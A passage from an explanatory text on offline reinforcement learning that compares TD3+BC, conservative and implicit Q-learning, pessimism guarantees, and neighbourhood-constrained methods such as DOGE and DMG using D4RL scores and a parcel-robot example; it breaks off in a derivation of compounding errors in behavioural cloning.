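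This dilution gets worse as the data contain more bad behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze and a dataset of one optimal run and 99 runs of random actions. The one-step values fell nearly to zero far from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. Values learned by repeated backups stayed close to the true optimum.

The definition has two practical difficulties. States such as camera images rarely repeat, so an algorithm must infer from similar states which actions count as recorded. The definition also allows any action that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking, even if the dataset contains only one example of it. Three widely used methods handle these difficulties differently.

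### TD3+BC: staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an online algorithm work offline. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that also has an actor. Their version, TD3+BC, adds a behavioural cloning term to the actor's objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

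The first part rewards a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance between them the same whether a task has rewards of 1 or 1,000. Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout. Their only other change was to rescale the state features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The penalty is soft, so the actor can still choose actions that are not in the data. Suppose speed ranges from −1 to 1, the recorded speed is 0.2, and the rescaled value rises by 0.2 per unit of speed. The actor then maximises $2.5 \times 0.2x - (x - 0.2)^2$, which gives $x = 0.45$, a speed near the recorded one. If an error made the slope five times as steep, the actor would choose full speed. The squared distance also works badly when the data contain very different actions for the same situation. If half the runs turn hard left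 at the lift and half turn hard right, the penalty alone is smallest for driving straight ahead, which none of the runs did.

On 15 D4RL datasets for simulated walking and running robots, TD3+BC averaged 65 points and behavioural cloning averaged 40, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. TD3+BC never did worse than cloning. Without the cloning term, its performance collapsed on nearly every dataset except some of those with random actions. Moving $\alpha$ to 1, closer to imitation, or to 4, closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, lowered the scores on some tasks. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which extends the method, reports that it had become a de facto standard baseline by then.

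Fujimoto and Gu also found that an offline policy with a reasonable average score could still do very badly in one of its ten test episodes, while policies that TD3 had trained online performed consistently. This held for every offline algorithm they tried. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy can't be the cause. They suspect poor generalisation to states that are not in the data.

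### Conservative Q-learning: lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) corrects the value function and leaves the policy free to maximise it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error between an estimate and its target $y$:

$$\min_{Q}\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat{\pi}_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

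Here $\hat{\pi}_\beta$ gives the frequencies of actions in the dataset. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term pushes down the highest estimates. The second term pushes up the estimates for the recorded actions.

In the corridor where the logs contain only walking pace, suppose the value estimates are 0.9 for walking pace and a mistaken 1.3 for full speed. The penalty pushes the full-speed estimate down with a force of $0.6\alpha$ and the walking-pace estimate up with the same force. The squared error keeps the walking-pace estimate near its target, but the logs have no full-speed data to counter the downward push. The full-speed estimate keeps falling, and the push weakens only once that estimate is well below the one for walking pace.

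Being cautious about every action would be needlessly strict, since the agent only needs to avoid overrating the policy it will follow. Kumar and colleagues therefore aim for a lower bound on the policy's average value. In their analysis, the penalty pushes down actions in proportion to the current policy $\pi$. In a table with one entry per action, each update then gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat{\pi}_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

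Consider logs with walking pace 90% of the time and jogging pace 10%, and a policy that takes each half the time. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the estimated value of walking by 0.04 and lowers that of jogging by 0.4. This slightly overestimates the frequent action but underestimates the policy's average value by 0.18, which is the safer direction for an error. Kumar and colleagues prove that the average estimate stays below the true value if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, and that a smaller $\alpha$ suffices with more data.

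The correction depends on how often an action occurs, not how good it is, so CQL also raises the value of frequent bad actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data in different proportions and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. CQL still handled such mixtures far better than earlier methods. On mixed data for the simulated walker Walker2d, Kumar and colleagues report a score of 91 for CQL, while no earlier method exceeded 3.

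### Implicit Q-learning: learning values from recorded actions only

Kostrikov and colleagues avoid the problem of valuing unrecorded actions during training by never asking for their values. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), estimates the restricted maximum with a statistic called an expectile. An average is the number $m$ with the smallest mean squared distance to the data. The $\tau$-expectile is the same except that values above $m$ have weight $\tau$ and values below it have weight $1 - \tau$:

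$$m_\tau = \arg\min_m\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x < m)|\,(x - m)^2\,\big]$$

For the values 0 and 10, equally frequent, and $\tau = 0.9$, the weighted distances must balance:

$$0.9\,(10 - m) = 0.1\,(m - 0) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 9$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ the result is the average, 5, and with $\tau = 0.99$ it is 9.9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest recorded value, without a search over actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that in this limit the method recovers the in-sample optimal values exactly, assuming a perfect fit. For a fixed $\tau$, the expectile still depends on how often each value occurs. If only one record in ten has the value 10, the 0.9-expectile drops from 9 to 5.

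IQL trains two functions in turn. A state value $V(s)$ is fitted to the expectile of the recorded actions' values, and $Q$ is fitted to targets that use $V$:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The separate $V$ prevents lucky outcomes from inflating an action's estimated value. If an action leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, it is worth 5, but the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 9. The second loss averages over each action's outcomes, and the first loss then favours the actions with higher averages.

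To turn these values into a policy, IQL uses advantage-weighted imitation. This is behavioural cloning in which actions that are better than the state's value count for more:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}\, \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

The two routes onward from the lift have values of 0.81 and 0.53. With $\beta = 10$, the quick route gets 16 times the weight of the slow one, and the policy takes it about 94% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, that falls to about 70%, and with $\beta = 0$ the method is plain cloning. There are other ways to extract a policy from the same values, and the choice matters a good deal.

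A larger $\tau$ approximates the maximum more closely but makes training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking and running tasks and 0.9 for mazes. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting $\tau$ too high cut IQL's total return by 16%, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as the typical value.

### What the scores say about stitching

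Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on two groups of D4RL tasks. The locomotion datasets contain many nearly optimal runs. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The data for the larger mazes contain few or no nearly optimal runs, so the agent has to stitch. The table gives average scores per dataset.

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
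| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 52 | 17 |
| Cloning the best 10% of runs | 74 | 22 |
| One-step improvement | 76 | 21 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 |

On the locomotion tasks, discarding the worst 90% of the runs and copying the rest does almost as well as any of the algorithms. High scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent can find behaviour better than its best examples. The methods' scores differ clearly on AntMaze. TD3+BC does well in the smallest maze but almost always fails in the larger ones, although it uses repeated backups and could in principle stitch together parts of different runs.

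### What pessimism can guarantee

All three methods are cautious in some way, but none measures how uncertain each estimate is. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an idealised method that does. They consider undiscounted episodes of $H$ steps and study the regret, which is how far the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

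Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the correct one-step target at step $h$, given the agent's own estimates for later steps, minus the agent's estimate $\hat{Q}_h(s,a)$. It is negative for an overrated action. The regret then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[\iota_h\big]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\iota_h\big]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \hat{Q}_h(s_h,a)\big(\pi^*_h - \hat{\pi}_h\big)(a \mid s_h)\Big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

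- **Spurious correlation** is the overrating of the actions that the agent chooses. It tends to be large because the agent chooses actions for their high estimates, and a poorly sampled action can look good by chance. The term has nothing to do with misleading cues such as the blue door.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the error along the optimal policy's path. The optimal policy does not depend on the dataset, so no selection of lucky estimates occurs here, but the data may contain too little about that path.
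- **Optimisation error** comes from failing to pick the action with the highest estimate. It is zero or negative for an agent that always picks it.

A two-armed bandit, which has one state, two actions and a single step, gives a numerical example of the split. Suppose the robot chooses between two routes whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. The logs contain 100 trips on the first route and only one on the second, which happened to go well. A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty from each route's average reward. The penalty, here $2/\sqrt{N}$, shrinks as the number of records $N$ for that route grows.

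| | Frequent route | Rare route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True average reward | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded trips | 100 | 1 |
| Average in the logs | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.85 | −0.4 |

An agent that relies on the averages takes the rare route and has a regret of 1, the sum of 1.6 for spurious correlation, −0.05 for intrinsic uncertainty and −0.55 for optimisation error. An agent that uses the lower confidence bound takes the frequent route and has a regret of 0. The bound underestimates that route's value by 0.15, so the three parts are −0.15, 0.15 and 0. Over many such datasets, the agent that relies on the averages chooses wrongly 16% of the time, and the one that uses the bound does so 0.3% of the time.

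Jin and colleagues extend this to whole episodes with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the last step, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimated target, and takes the best action that remains. The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimated target is within its penalty of the correct one. No action is then overrated, so the spurious correlation term cannot be positive. The underrating is at most twice the penalty, which leaves

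$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Only the penalties along the optimal path appear in the bound. The data may cover everything else badly, and whoever collected them may have chosen actions in any way, as long as the rewards and transitions come from the MDP in which the agent will act. The argument also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the agent comes close to the in-sample optimal policy wherever the data cover that policy's path well. For linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues construct suitable penalties and prove that no algorithm can have a better worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode.

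The guarantee is weak when the best behaviour is rare in the data. If the true averages in the bandit are swapped, so that the route with a single record is the better one, the cautious agent misses it 79% of the time and the trusting agent only 16%. The bound still holds, but it allows a regret of 4 when the largest possible regret is 1. Pessimism helps most when the people who produced the data usually acted well, or when there are many rare actions. With 100 rare and worthless routes instead of one, the trusting agent would almost certainly choose one of them, while the cautious agent, with its penalty doubled, would still avoid them all more than 99.9% of the time.

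Valid penalties are also hard to find outside simple problems. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that neural networks offer neither a formula for the uncertainty nor useful visit counts. They train several Q-functions and use their disagreement as the penalty. Because this measure is unreliable early in training, they add a cloning term like TD3+BC's and gradually fade it out. The theorem does not cover penalties that are only approximately right, or a second building, where the rewards and transitions may differ from those that produced the logs.

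### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can affect behaviour so strongly that the recorded rewards hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on standard datasets after replacing every reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They then scored the agents by the true reward. On a medium-quality dataset for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, an algorithm with provable pessimism called ATAC produced these scores:

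| Source of the behaviour | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The recorded data | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning | 53 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 85 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 94 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92 |
| ATAC, negated rewards | 92 |

When testing the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the recorded steps in which Hopper falls. This removal doesn't explain the result, because ATAC scored 88 with the true rewards when the same steps were removed.

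They attribute this to pessimism, which gives the agent a survival instinct, meaning a tendency to stay where the data are for as long as possible. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward under the constraint that it never enters states or takes actions outside the data. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the constraint is left. A recorded Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so staying within the data means staying upright, and in this dataset the runs that stay upright longest also score highest. Behavioural cloning ignores long-term consequences because it copies actions one at a time, including those that lead to a fall many steps later.

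The effect disappears when the data lack such a bias. Every run of the simulated runner HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. In most cases, HalfCheetah agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than cloning. Agents with wrong rewards also generally fell behind on Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, which contain both good and bad ways to stay upright. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d dataset, CQL scored 81 with true rewards and 2 with zero rewards.

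The result looks stronger than it is because Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose settings for most algorithms. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings of each of these algorithms and kept the one with the best true score. The agents never received the true reward, but someone with no usable reward could not choose settings this way.

A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned from rewards. On the Hopper dataset, ATAC beats cloning by 32 points with the true rewards and by about 40 without them. Li and colleagues recommend also training every algorithm on wrong rewards to show how much of a score comes from maximising return. Cloning the best tenth of the runs is a useful second check because it shows how much an agent could gain just by copying good examples. AntMaze passes this second check, but Li and colleagues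 did not include it in their wrong-reward experiments.

The bias in the data can also work against the user, and correcting the rewards may not help. Suppose the parcel robot's recording software crashed whenever the robot drove onto a certain ramp, so every recorded run over the ramp ended there. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid the ramp, even if it were the quickest way to the mailroom and the company raised the reward for fast delivery.

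## How far beyond the recorded actions can a value function be trusted?

A policy that uses only recorded actions cannot do better than the best combination of them. Suppose the parcel robot has to pass through a narrow door, and its speed can range from −1 to 1. Some drivers went through at 0.2 and delivered the parcel on the fifth action from there, which gives a value of 0.66. Others went through at 0.8, scraped the frame and delivered on the sixth action, for a value of 0.59. At 0.5 the robot would deliver on the fourth action, for a value of 0.73, but nobody drove at that speed. The in-sample optimal policy therefore goes through at 0.2, and would still do so with more logs from the same drivers.

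Methods that keep the whole policy statistically close to the behaviour policy, such as TD3+BC, face a further ceiling. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the two policies differ by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in total variation (a measure of the distance between probability distributions), then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_\beta) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

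where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The inequality is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows any return at all once $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ exceeds 0.005. It does explain why a dataset with a few good actions among many bad ones holds such methods back, even though the good actions are there to copy.

Leaving the recorded actions only pays if the value estimates remain accurate for some distance around them.

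### Interpolating between recorded actions

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For the speeds 0.2 and 0.8, it is the range between them. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, observed that Q-networks tend to be accurate inside the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs and just beyond its edge, but inaccurate further out.

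Their test environment was a line from −10 to 10, where an agent moves up to 1 per step and the reward rises smoothly towards the right end. They generated datasets of 200 steps that covered different regions of states and actions, trained TD3 on each, and compared the learned values with the true returns.

They also give a theoretical explanation for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime. Let $x$ be an unseen state-action pair, $x_{\mathcal{D}}$ the nearest recorded pair and $d$ the distance between them. Then, for some constant $C$,

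$$|Q(x) - Q(x_{\mathcal{D}})| \le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|, \|x_{\mathcal{D}}\|)}\,\sqrt{d} + 2d\right)$$

This bounds the difference between two estimates, but not how far either is from the truth. The bound depends on the distance to the data much more than on the hull itself. For a point inside the hull, that distance can't exceed the spread of the data.

Suppose half the drivers steered the robot hard left to pass a pillar and the other half steered it hard right. Driving straight ahead lies in the middle of the hull, and a smooth network may well assign it about as high a value as the two recorded actions, but the robot would hit the pillar. Interpolation is unusually easy in Li and colleagues' test environment because it has a smooth reward and no obstacles.

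Their algorithm, DOGE, trains a second network $g$ to predict how far an arbitrary action $\hat{a}$ is from the actions recorded in similar states:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D},\; \hat{a} \sim \text{uniform}}\Big[\big(\|a - \hat{a}\| - g(s,\hat{a})\big)^2\Big]$$

The squared error makes $g$ output the average distance. If the speeds 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common, $g$ is 0.3 everywhere between them and rises to 0.5 at full speed. The actor then maximises the Q-function while keeping its average $g$ within a threshold $G$, which defaults to the average of $g$ over the recorded actions. Here $G$ is also 0.3, so the actor may choose any speed from 0.2 to 0.8. TD3+BC's squared penalty would pull it towards the average recorded speed, regardless of which speed in that range was best.

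The threshold $G$ strongly affects DOGE's score. On the medium-quality Hopper dataset, DOGE scored 45 with $G$ at the 30th percentile of the recorded distances, 99 at both the 50th and the 70th, and 92 at the 90th. With $G$ at the maximum, the average score fell to 33, with a standard deviation of 54 over five runs.

### Mildly conservative Q-learning

CQL also lowers the values of good unrecorded actions. According to Mao and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues argued in 2022 that such penalties make the value function generalise less well. Their alternative, mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ), trains the values of unrecorded actions towards a target that is roughly the highest estimated value among actions that a learned model of the behaviour policy would produce.

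At the narrow door, a speed of 0.5 would get a target of about 0.66, the value of creeping through. That is still below its true value of 0.73, but the algorithm no longer pushes the estimate far below the estimates for recorded actions. An overrated action gets the same target, so its overestimate doesn't inflate the values of earlier actions.

### Doubly mild generalisation

Doubly mild generalisation (DMG), the 2024 method of Mao and colleagues, starts from an analysis of how a single training step on a recorded action $a$ changes the estimate for a nearby unrecorded action $\tilde{a}$. Suppose that value estimates, their gradients, rewards and transition probabilities all change gradually with the action. For a small enough learning rate and an action close enough to $a$,

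$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,\tilde{a}) \approx Q(s,\tilde{a}) + C_1\Big[y(s,\tilde{a}) - Q(s,\tilde{a}) + C_2\|\tilde{a} - a\|\Big]$$

Here $y(s,\tilde{a})$ is the target the algorithm would use if the dataset contained $\tilde{a}$. The factor $C_1$ is the learning rate times the overlap between the two gradients, and lies between 0 and 1. $C_2$ is a bounded constant. A step on $a$ therefore acts like a step on $\tilde{a}$ towards its own target, plus an error that shrinks as the two actions get closer.

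This is a reason to trust estimates close to the data, but it covers only one update, and errors can add up over many updates. The assumption of gradual change also fails at a door frame, for example, where a slightly different steering angle can cause a collision.

DMG limits generalisation in two ways. It considers only actions within a distance $\epsilon_a$ of some recorded action, and it gives their values a reduced weight $\lambda$ in the target. If $A_{\mathcal{D}}(s')$ contains the actions recorded in the next state and $A_{\epsilon}(s')$ also contains their neighbours, the target is

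$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\lambda \max_{a' \in A_{\epsilon}(s')} Q(s',a') + (1-\lambda) \max_{a' \in A_{\mathcal{D}}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives in-sample learning. Suppose the corridor action with the mistaken estimate of 1.3 were only slightly faster than walking pace, and walking pace is worth 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the target for the turn into the corridor is $0.9 \times (0.25 \times 1.3 + 0.75 \times 0.9) = 0.9$. The true value is 0.81 and ordinary Q-learning gives 1.17, so the error shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09.

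Mao and colleagues describe this as lowering the discount factor for generalisation errors from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$, which is accurate for a feedback loop that runs through an unrecorded action. In the earlier example of such a loop, values grew without limit once the unrecorded estimate moved more than about 1.1 times as far as the recorded one. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and the in-sample part of the target held fixed, that threshold rises to about 4.4.

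But once an error has reached a recorded value, it passes to earlier actions through both maxima at the full rate $\gamma$. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related update and accordingly treats $\lambda$ as scaling each correction while the discount factor stays at $\gamma$.

#### The two theorems

Mao and colleagues compare DMG with the in-sample optimal policy under two opposite assumptions about the network.

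In the oracle case, the estimates for all actions within $\epsilon_a$ of the data are assumed to change exactly as if the dataset contained those actions. Repeated updates then converge to a single value function, and in every recorded state the resulting policy is at least as good as the in-sample optimal policy. This result follows mostly from the assumption, because having more actions to choose from can't hurt if their values are right.

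In the worst case, the estimates for unrecorded actions may be wrong in any way that respects one condition: two actions at distance $d$ in the same state have estimates that differ by at most $K_Q d$. The best estimate near the data then exceeds the best recorded one by at most $\epsilon_a K_Q$, and only a share $\lambda$ of this enters each target. Summed over $k$ updates, this gives

$$Q^{k}_{\text{in}}(s,a) \;\le\; Q^{k}_{\text{DMG}}(s,a) \;\le\; Q^{k}_{\text{in}}(s,a) + \frac{\lambda\, \epsilon_a K_Q\, \gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^k)$$

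for every recorded pair, where $Q_{\text{in}}$ comes from in-sample learning. With $\lambda = 0.25$, $\epsilon_a = 0.1$, $K_Q = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the overestimation can't exceed 0.225. With a discount factor of 0.99 the limit is about 2.5, which is no help to a robot that can earn at most 1.

A further theorem turns this into a floor on performance. If transition probabilities also change gradually with the action, at a rate of at most $K_P$, and $\epsilon_a$ is small enough, then for some constant $C$

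$$J(\pi_{\text{DMG}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{in}}) - \frac{C K_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_a$$

The proof shows what "small enough" means. If the best recorded action in a state beats every other recorded action by at least $\delta$, it requires

$$\epsilon_a < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}{K_Q\,(1-\gamma+\lambda\gamma)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, $K_Q = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, this is about 0.03 when the discount factor is 0.9 and 0.004 when it is 0.99, for actions between −1 and 1. Under this condition, DMG always stays within $\epsilon_a$ of the best recorded action. The guarantee therefore covers tiny adjustments to the in-sample policy's actions, but not a jump from 0.2 to 0.5 at the narrow door.

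#### The algorithm and its scores

The practical version penalises distance from the recorded actions rather than enforcing a fixed limit. An actor maximises the Q-function minus $\nu$ times the squared distance between its action and the recorded actions, giving better recorded actions more weight. The target uses the actor's action in place of the maximum over neighbours, and IQL's expectile in place of the in-sample maximum. Mao and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.25$ throughout.

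DMG averaged 73 points on six AntMaze datasets, and IQL averaged 65. The table gives averages for the locomotion datasets, grouped by the behaviour that produced the data.

| Source of the data (3 datasets each) | IQL | DMG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 9 | 18 |
| A medium-quality policy | 64 | 83 |
| All experience up to medium quality | 71 | 81 |
| Medium-quality and expert policies | 96 | 105 |
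| An expert policy | 105 | 107 |

The gain is smallest for expert data, where the best actions are probably already in the dataset, as expected from the argument about ceilings. When Mao and colleagues added DMG to SQL, another in-sample method, SQL's total score over nine datasets rose from 748 to 804, but its scores on all three mixtures of medium and expert data fell slightly.

Both forms of restraint matter. As $\lambda$ rose towards 1, the value estimates grew and in several runs diverged. Lowering $\nu$ also raised the estimates. Moderate settings of both gave the best performance. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that DMG may be too cautious if the network suits the task so well that its estimates are accurate for all actions.

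### How large should the neighbourhood be?

In 2025, Mao and colleagues proposed adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ), which varies how far it searches from each recorded action instead of using a fixed distance. The search radius is $\epsilon e^{-\alpha A(s,a)}$, where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the state's average. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the radius is 0.04 around an action with an advantage of 0.5 and 0.27 around one with an advantage of −0.5. The search is wider around bad actions because they leave more room for improvement, and narrower around good ones to limit error in the estimated values.

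They also prove that, with enough samples in a state, such neighbourhoods closely approximate the set of actions that the behaviour policy might take there. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of action components. The AntMaze robot's actions have eight components, so halving the radius multiplies the number of samples needed by at least 256. The theorem concerns which actions are plausible and does not establish whether their estimated values are right.

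Other successors return to the convex hull. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) argues that most methods for reducing overestimation constrain the agent too much, and tries to improve the value estimates throughout the hull and in a margin around it. Yang and colleagues average the estimates for two randomly perturbed versions of the policy's action, one close to it and one further away, and blend the average with an in-sample value.

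Yang and colleagues also derive a condition under which their idealised policy is no worse than its in-sample counterpart. The perturbed actions must be better on average than the in-sample policy's choices, by enough to offset any loss from the rest of the blend. This condition depends on the true values of unrecorded actions, which the dataset doesn't contain.

*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues) extends DMG to teams. It limits how far the joint action can be from the data, because small deviations by individual agents combine into a larger one. If nine agents each deviate by 0.1, the joint action moves a Euclidean distance of 0.3. The method beat earlier ones on most tasks in simulated robotics and the strategy game StarCraft II. Actions in StarCraft are discrete, so a theorem about gradual change between neighbouring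 actions can't explain the success there.

### Training on differences within the dataset

Other methods use differences within the dataset to try to prepare the value function for unfamiliar data. Adversarial data splitting (ADS), published in 2024, repeatedly divides the data into a training part and a validation part, searching for the division that makes them differ most. It then uses meta-learning to train a model that copes with the difference. For the parcel robot, one part might contain mostly slow drives through empty corridors and the other mostly fast drives through crowded ones.

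Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Latent Distribution Representation Learning*, object that such splits produce only a limited variety of differences. Their method, LAD, assumes that a dataset already mixes several distributions, because different policies produced it or because one policy behaved differently over time. It works in three stages:

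1. A clustering algorithm sorts a large batch of state-action pairs, such as 5,000, into a few groups. Five groups worked well.
2. One network learns features that make the groups easy to tell apart but are poor for predicting values. The method then reassigns each pair to the group with the nearest centre.
3. Another network learns features that predict values well but make the groups hard to tell apart. The actor trains on the resulting Q-function.

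The last two stages alternate. To support the method, Wang and colleagues adapt a bound from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one distribution and face another. For a predictor $h$, groups $P_i$ and an unseen target distribution $T$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_i \varepsilon_{P_i}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{M \in O} d(M,T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,j} d(P_i,P_j) + c$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the prediction error, $d$ measures the difference between distributions, $O$ is a set of reference distributions and $c$ is the error of the best single predictor for both the groups and the target.

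Training can reduce the error on the groups and the differences between their features. Wang and colleagues argue that more varied groups also bring $O$ closer to the target, but nobody can check this without data from the target. They treat $c$ as negligible, but it may not be if the same action in the same apparent situation has a different value in the target, as can happen in a second building.

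### What the benchmark scores measure

The table gives average D4RL scores. The locomotion column covers the nine datasets that the papers on DOGE, DMG and LAD have in common.

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 77 | 65 |
| DOGE | 81 | 67 |
| DMG | 90 | 73 |
| TD3+BC | 76 | – |
| TD3+BC with ADS | 86 | – |
| TD3+BC with LAD | 85 | – |
| MCQ | 85 | – |
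| MCQ with ADS | 90 | – |
| MCQ with LAD | 96 | – |

Gaps of a few points between papers mean little, because the teams tuned and ran their methods separately. Within the LAD paper, ADS and LAD do about equally well with TD3+BC. LAD's lead with MCQ comes mainly from the mixtures of medium and expert data.

All of these agents acted in the environment that had produced their data, with the same simulated body, physics and rewards. A higher score therefore shows that an agent earned more return in that environment. For the parcel robot, this would mean faster trips through the first building, but it would give no evidence about how the robot would perform in a second one. "Generalisation" in the names of these methods refers to unrecorded actions or to shifts in the mixture of states and actions.

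Even in the familiar environment, the gain may not come entirely from better value estimates for unrecorded actions. DMG and IQL also use their learned values differently. DMG's actor maximises the Q-function directly, whereas IQL extracts its policy by weighted imitation. Tuning also contributes. Mao and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.1 or 10 in the locomotion tasks, depending on whether the data included expert behaviour, and Li and colleagues chose DOGE's weight on the Q-function from five candidates according to the task. A company with logs of unknown quality would have to guess these settings.

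In a harder test in the DOGE paper, Li and colleagues removed about a tenth of each dataset for the medium and large AntMaze tasks by deleting all data from two small areas on the route to the goal. They then trained the agents again. Joining recorded runs was no longer enough, because every run through those areas now had a gap.

| Method | Full data (4 datasets) | Two areas missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
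| TD3+BC | 0 | 0 |
| CQL | 42 | 5 |
| IQL | 59 | 6 |
| DOGE | 61 | 28 |

DOGE kept nearly half of its score, while CQL and IQL lost about nine tenths of theirs. But DOGE's results varied widely between runs, averaging 33 with a standard deviation of 27 on one medium maze. The deletion removed states as well as actions, so the test shows that DOGE can sometimes cross a short stretch missing from the data when the rest of the maze is covered. It doesn't separately measure how accurate the value estimates are for unrecorded actions in recorded states.

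## What happens when the agent reaches states that the data do not contain?

An agent can reach states outside its data even if nobody deletes part of the maze. The parcel robot might take a turn too wide, overcorrect and roll into the unrecorded corner behind the ground-floor kitchen. Its behaviour there depends entirely on how its networks generalise from other places.

### How small mistakes add up

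Behavioural cloning shows the effect most simply because it has no value function that could go wrong. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability $e = 0.001$ at each step in familiar states, and an episode lasts $H = 100$ steps. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If the robot is lost from then on, every remaining step is a mistake too, so the expected total is

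$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \approx 4.9$$

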